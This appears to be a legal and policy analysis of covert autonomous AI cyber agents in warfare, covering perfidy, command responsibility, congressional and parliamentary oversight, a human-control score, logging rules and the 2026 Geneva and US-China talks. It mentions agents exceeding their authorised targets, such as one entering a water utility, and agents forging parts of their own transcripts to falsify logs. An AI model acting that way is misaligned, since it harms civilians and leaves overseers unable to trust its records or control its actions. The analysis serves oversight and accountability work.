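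Intruders in computer networks almost always pretend to be legitimate users. Most of these disguises are not perfidy, because nobody dies or is captured. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether an attack that deceives only a machine can be perfidy. In their example, malicious code presents false medical credentials to an enemy commander's pacemaker and stops his heart. Some thought this was perfidy because it betrayed the device's trust, while others thought only a human being's trust can be betrayed.

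The narrower view would benefit operators of AI agents, because an agent may deceive dozens of systems without deceiving a person. On either view, an AI persona that posed as a nurse to lure a soldier into an ambush would be perfidious. The agent in the utility did not capture or injure anyone, so Article 37 would not help the neutral country. If the agent had caused a death, investigators would have to work out which false identity it had used and which person or system had accepted that identity.

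### Whether a commander could be convicted

A state can owe compensation without anyone having committed a crime. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, covers the criminal responsibility of individuals. Article 28 makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

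The article assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, but an AI agent cannot form criminal intent. Malik and colleagues add that a commander may not have known enough to be held responsible. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat general tried for crimes in Bosnia, an appeals court held that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough under the statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader, but knowing that an agent could enter a water utility's systems is still not the same as knowing that it was about to.

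Prosecutors could instead charge the officer who released the agent. They would generally have to prove that he meant to attack civilian objects or knew that the agent would do so in the ordinary course of events. Recklessness would usually not be enough. A conviction in the utility case therefore looks unlikely unless warnings from earlier tests had shown him that the outcome was close to certain.

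The rule also gives commanders a perverse incentive to prefer agents that don't report back, since a commander who receives no reports knows less and so has less to answer for. The "should have known" standard limits this advantage, because a court can ask why the commander chose not to receive reports. The evidence would be in test results, warnings and internal military messages. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members of the court, but it can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory.

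Rebecca Crootof, a law professor whom both 2026 papers cite, has proposed treating serious harm from autonomous weapons as a "war tort". The state would have to pay even if no individual had the necessary intent. This approach suits accidents better than criminal law does, but the victim would still have to identify the state.

### Who is told in Washington

In the United States, who hears about a secret operation depends on which agency conducts it and under what legal authority. For covert action, the president must sign a finding and inform the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may at first inform only eight senior members.

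Section 394 of Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces, exempts clandestine military cyber operations from the rules on covert action by treating them as a "traditional military activity". It defines clandestine operations to include those that the government does not intend to acknowledge, so a cyber operation that military doctrine would call covert may be clandestine in law. Army Cyber Command could therefore release a hidden agent without a presidential finding if the operation fell within that section.

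Malik and colleagues criticise how covert AI operations are reported to Congress afterwards. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees on its cyber operations every quarter, but it must report a raid to kill or capture a named person within 48 hours. They conclude that Congress gets quarterly summaries but never a report on the release of a particular agent.

This comparison leaves out two neighbouring sections. Section 395 requires written notice within 48 hours of a "sensitive" military cyber operation, and section 396 requires the same after the use of a cyber capability as a weapon. The gap is therefore smaller than the comparison suggests, but it still exists because notice comes only after the event. Whether an operation is sensitive also depends largely on the Pentagon's own estimates, such as those of collateral effects. A deadline of 48 hours after an operation also suits a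 single strike better than an agent that may stay in a network for months.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use. The January 2023 version does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Unless the Pentagon has since changed that clause, a drone that selects its own targets may need this review, but ECHOTRIBBLE would not. Other rules still require a legal review of cyber weapons, and section 396 requires the Pentagon to report the combined results to Congress.

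### Parliaments that may not ask

Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies. They found that the laws giving some committees the best access to secrets often exclude current operations. They had expected these committees to be the best prepared to oversee autonomous weapons.

| Body | Right to secret material | Obstacle to hearing about one current operation |
|---|---|---|
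| US intelligence committees | Yes | None for covert action, but military operations go to other committees |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | The committee and the prime minister must agree that the operation is over |
| Australian joint intelligence committee | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or planned |
| French intelligence delegation | Yes | The law excludes current operations and the instructions for them |
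| German control panel | Yes, but the government may refuse | It oversees the intelligence services, not the army's cyber forces |
| Indian defence committee | No | It has no right to classified briefings |

They conclude that at most one of the six, the American committees, could lawfully receive notice of a current operation. That is too strict for Britain, where the committee may also lawfully consider matters the prime minister refers to it or information the agencies volunteer. A British government could therefore inform the committee, but it doesn't have to.

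The authors read and classified the laws themselves, then checked their work by having three copies of a language model do the same task separately. The copies' classifications matched the authors' exactly in only 53 per cent of cases, though they agreed that one body in six could receive such a notice. The authors acknowledge that this check does not replace a second human reader.

One proposal would require a government to notify its oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive system that can act without approval for each attack and might affect civilian infrastructure. The government would state the target and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had weighed civilian harm against military advantage. The committee could question the reviewers in private and later publish a censored summary. The proposal draws partly on Canada's system, in which a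 minister may block a review of a current activity but must give reasons, and the block ends when the activity does.

The closed-door questioning matters most, because officials would find it harder to keep a false story consistent under questioning than to write a misleading page. Malik and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether this holds in secret oversight. Because a government could avoid the duty by never formally classifying a system as autonomous, they would tie the duty to the authorisation itself. Even then, a committee that has never heard of an operation cannot tell that a notice is missing.

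Notice would have given the committee a dated record, held outside the executive, to compare with news of the shutdown, though it would not have kept the agent out of the water utility. Requiring notice is probably the most practical proposal discussed here for a democracy, since it needs no treaty. It would not constrain China or Russia, where no independent body could receive such a notice.

### A score for human control

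Nayak and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, try to measure how much control a state has over a cyber weapon. They score each system from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it (U), can predict it (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A):

control score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

The minimum acceptable score rises with π, the probability that the most civilian of the possible targets is in fact civilian. With the chosen values, the minimum is 0.70π + 0.28, which gives 0.875 when π is 0.85 and 0.98 for a wholly civilian target. An agent that nobody could override would score at most 0.70 and fail in both cases.

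All eleven operations scored in the paper failed, with scores ranging from 0.19 for Industroyer2, an attack on Ukraine's grid, to 0.66 for Volt Typhoon. A hypothetical defensive system with an emergency stop and full records scored 0.91, high enough to pass for mixed targets but not for hospitals or waterworks. The paper also reports that three copies of a language model, applying the same criteria, scored this system between 0.80 and 0.82, too low to pass. It describes its weights and thresholds as illustrative.

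Other problems are more serious. Most of the eleven are worms and other malware whose developers fixed the rules in advance, so they reveal little about AI agents. The paper excludes the SolarWinds intrusion because people directed it, but the same seems to be true of Volt Typhoon. It gives NotPetya 0.29 for override, even though it says NotPetya had no built-in way to abort, which should earn 0. When public evidence is missing, the paper chooses the lower score. This makes failure, which is what the paper found, more likely, although the paper claims that the choice works against its finding. The five questions are a useful checklist for a weapons review, but the scores add little.

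The proposed treaty language could even weaken the law. A state would escape responsibility if its system had scored above the threshold and then caused harm by acting outside its programmed limits, whereas under the existing articles it would probably remain responsible. The neutral country in the example could lose its claim because the agent had acted outside those limits.

### Approval, prohibitions and logs

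Csernatoni and Pawlak want political approval and a written risk assessment for high-risk deployments. Signing takes a minister little time and gives investigators someone to question. But the signature covers only the release, and the agent makes its riskiest choices later. A minister who approves "the enemy's air-defence network" has neither approved nor excluded a water utility. Approval would be more useful if the minister also listed forbidden systems and set an end date. If an official skipped the approval, an inspector or informant inside the government might find out, but the victim could not.

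They also call for red lines on autonomous operations against hospitals, civilian critical infrastructure and nuclear command systems. Existing law forbids attacks on civilian objects, but a power station that supplies an army base may be a lawful target, so a full ban would go further. A ban limited to autonomous attacks would be hard to enforce because a victim who sees the power fail cannot tell whether a person approved the strike. A ban on all attacks against the listed systems would be easier to monitor, but states that value such targets are less likely to accept it.

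Requiring operators to keep logs would help with almost every rule in this area, because most of the missing evidence concerns what the agent did and what its operators knew. Csernatoni and Pawlak recommend logs, reports of serious failures and a means of suspending an agent. But they are writing mainly about civilian systems, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes. A log stored with a covert agent is dangerous for its operator because the enemy may find it. The operator could encrypt the log or send it home when communication is safe, but an inspector would still have to trust that it was complete. The agent itself might also falsify the log, as OpenAI's agents did when they forged parts of their own transcripts.

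AI companies' terms of use are an unreliable substitute for these rules. In February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military access to Claude. Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance. The defence department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI received a military contract within hours, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak.

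### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. At the end of the convention's review conference on 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

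UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

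An earlier draft, the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what an instrument might contain. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It would prohibit using such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". It recommends limits on duration and area, a responsible chain of command, and a way to deactivate the weapon or make it destroy itself. States would also have to investigate possible violations.

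A hidden drone that chose its own target would fall within this definition. A cyber agent might not, because the draft does not mention cyber operations or specify whether software counts as a weapon. The draft's provisions on self-destruction and investigation could also conflict, since a weapon that destroys itself may leave little to investigate.

The experts replaced this draft in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the text. The new version keeps the requirement for human control and judgement but drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing traceability matters most for covert weapons, because a state could promise to keep a human in control and other governments would have no agreed way to check.

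### The US-China incident channel

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and Beijing said it would be in November. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two sides were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as under development. Neither government appears to have confirmed that the November exchange took place or that the channel is working.

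At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the United States and China still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The US and China would still have to decide which incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country could trigger a warning. He says both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two countries to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down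 a hospital.

The channel would suit a company's accident much better than a covert operation. If OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese ministry, Washington could warn Beijing without admitting to espionage. But warning Beijing that a military agent had strayed into a Chinese hospital's network would reveal that the United States had released it, and perhaps what it had been looking for. A government would often prefer to say nothing and hope the hospital blamed a technical fault. It would have a stronger reason to speak if the agent had reached nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says such a case should quickly reach both countries' leaders.
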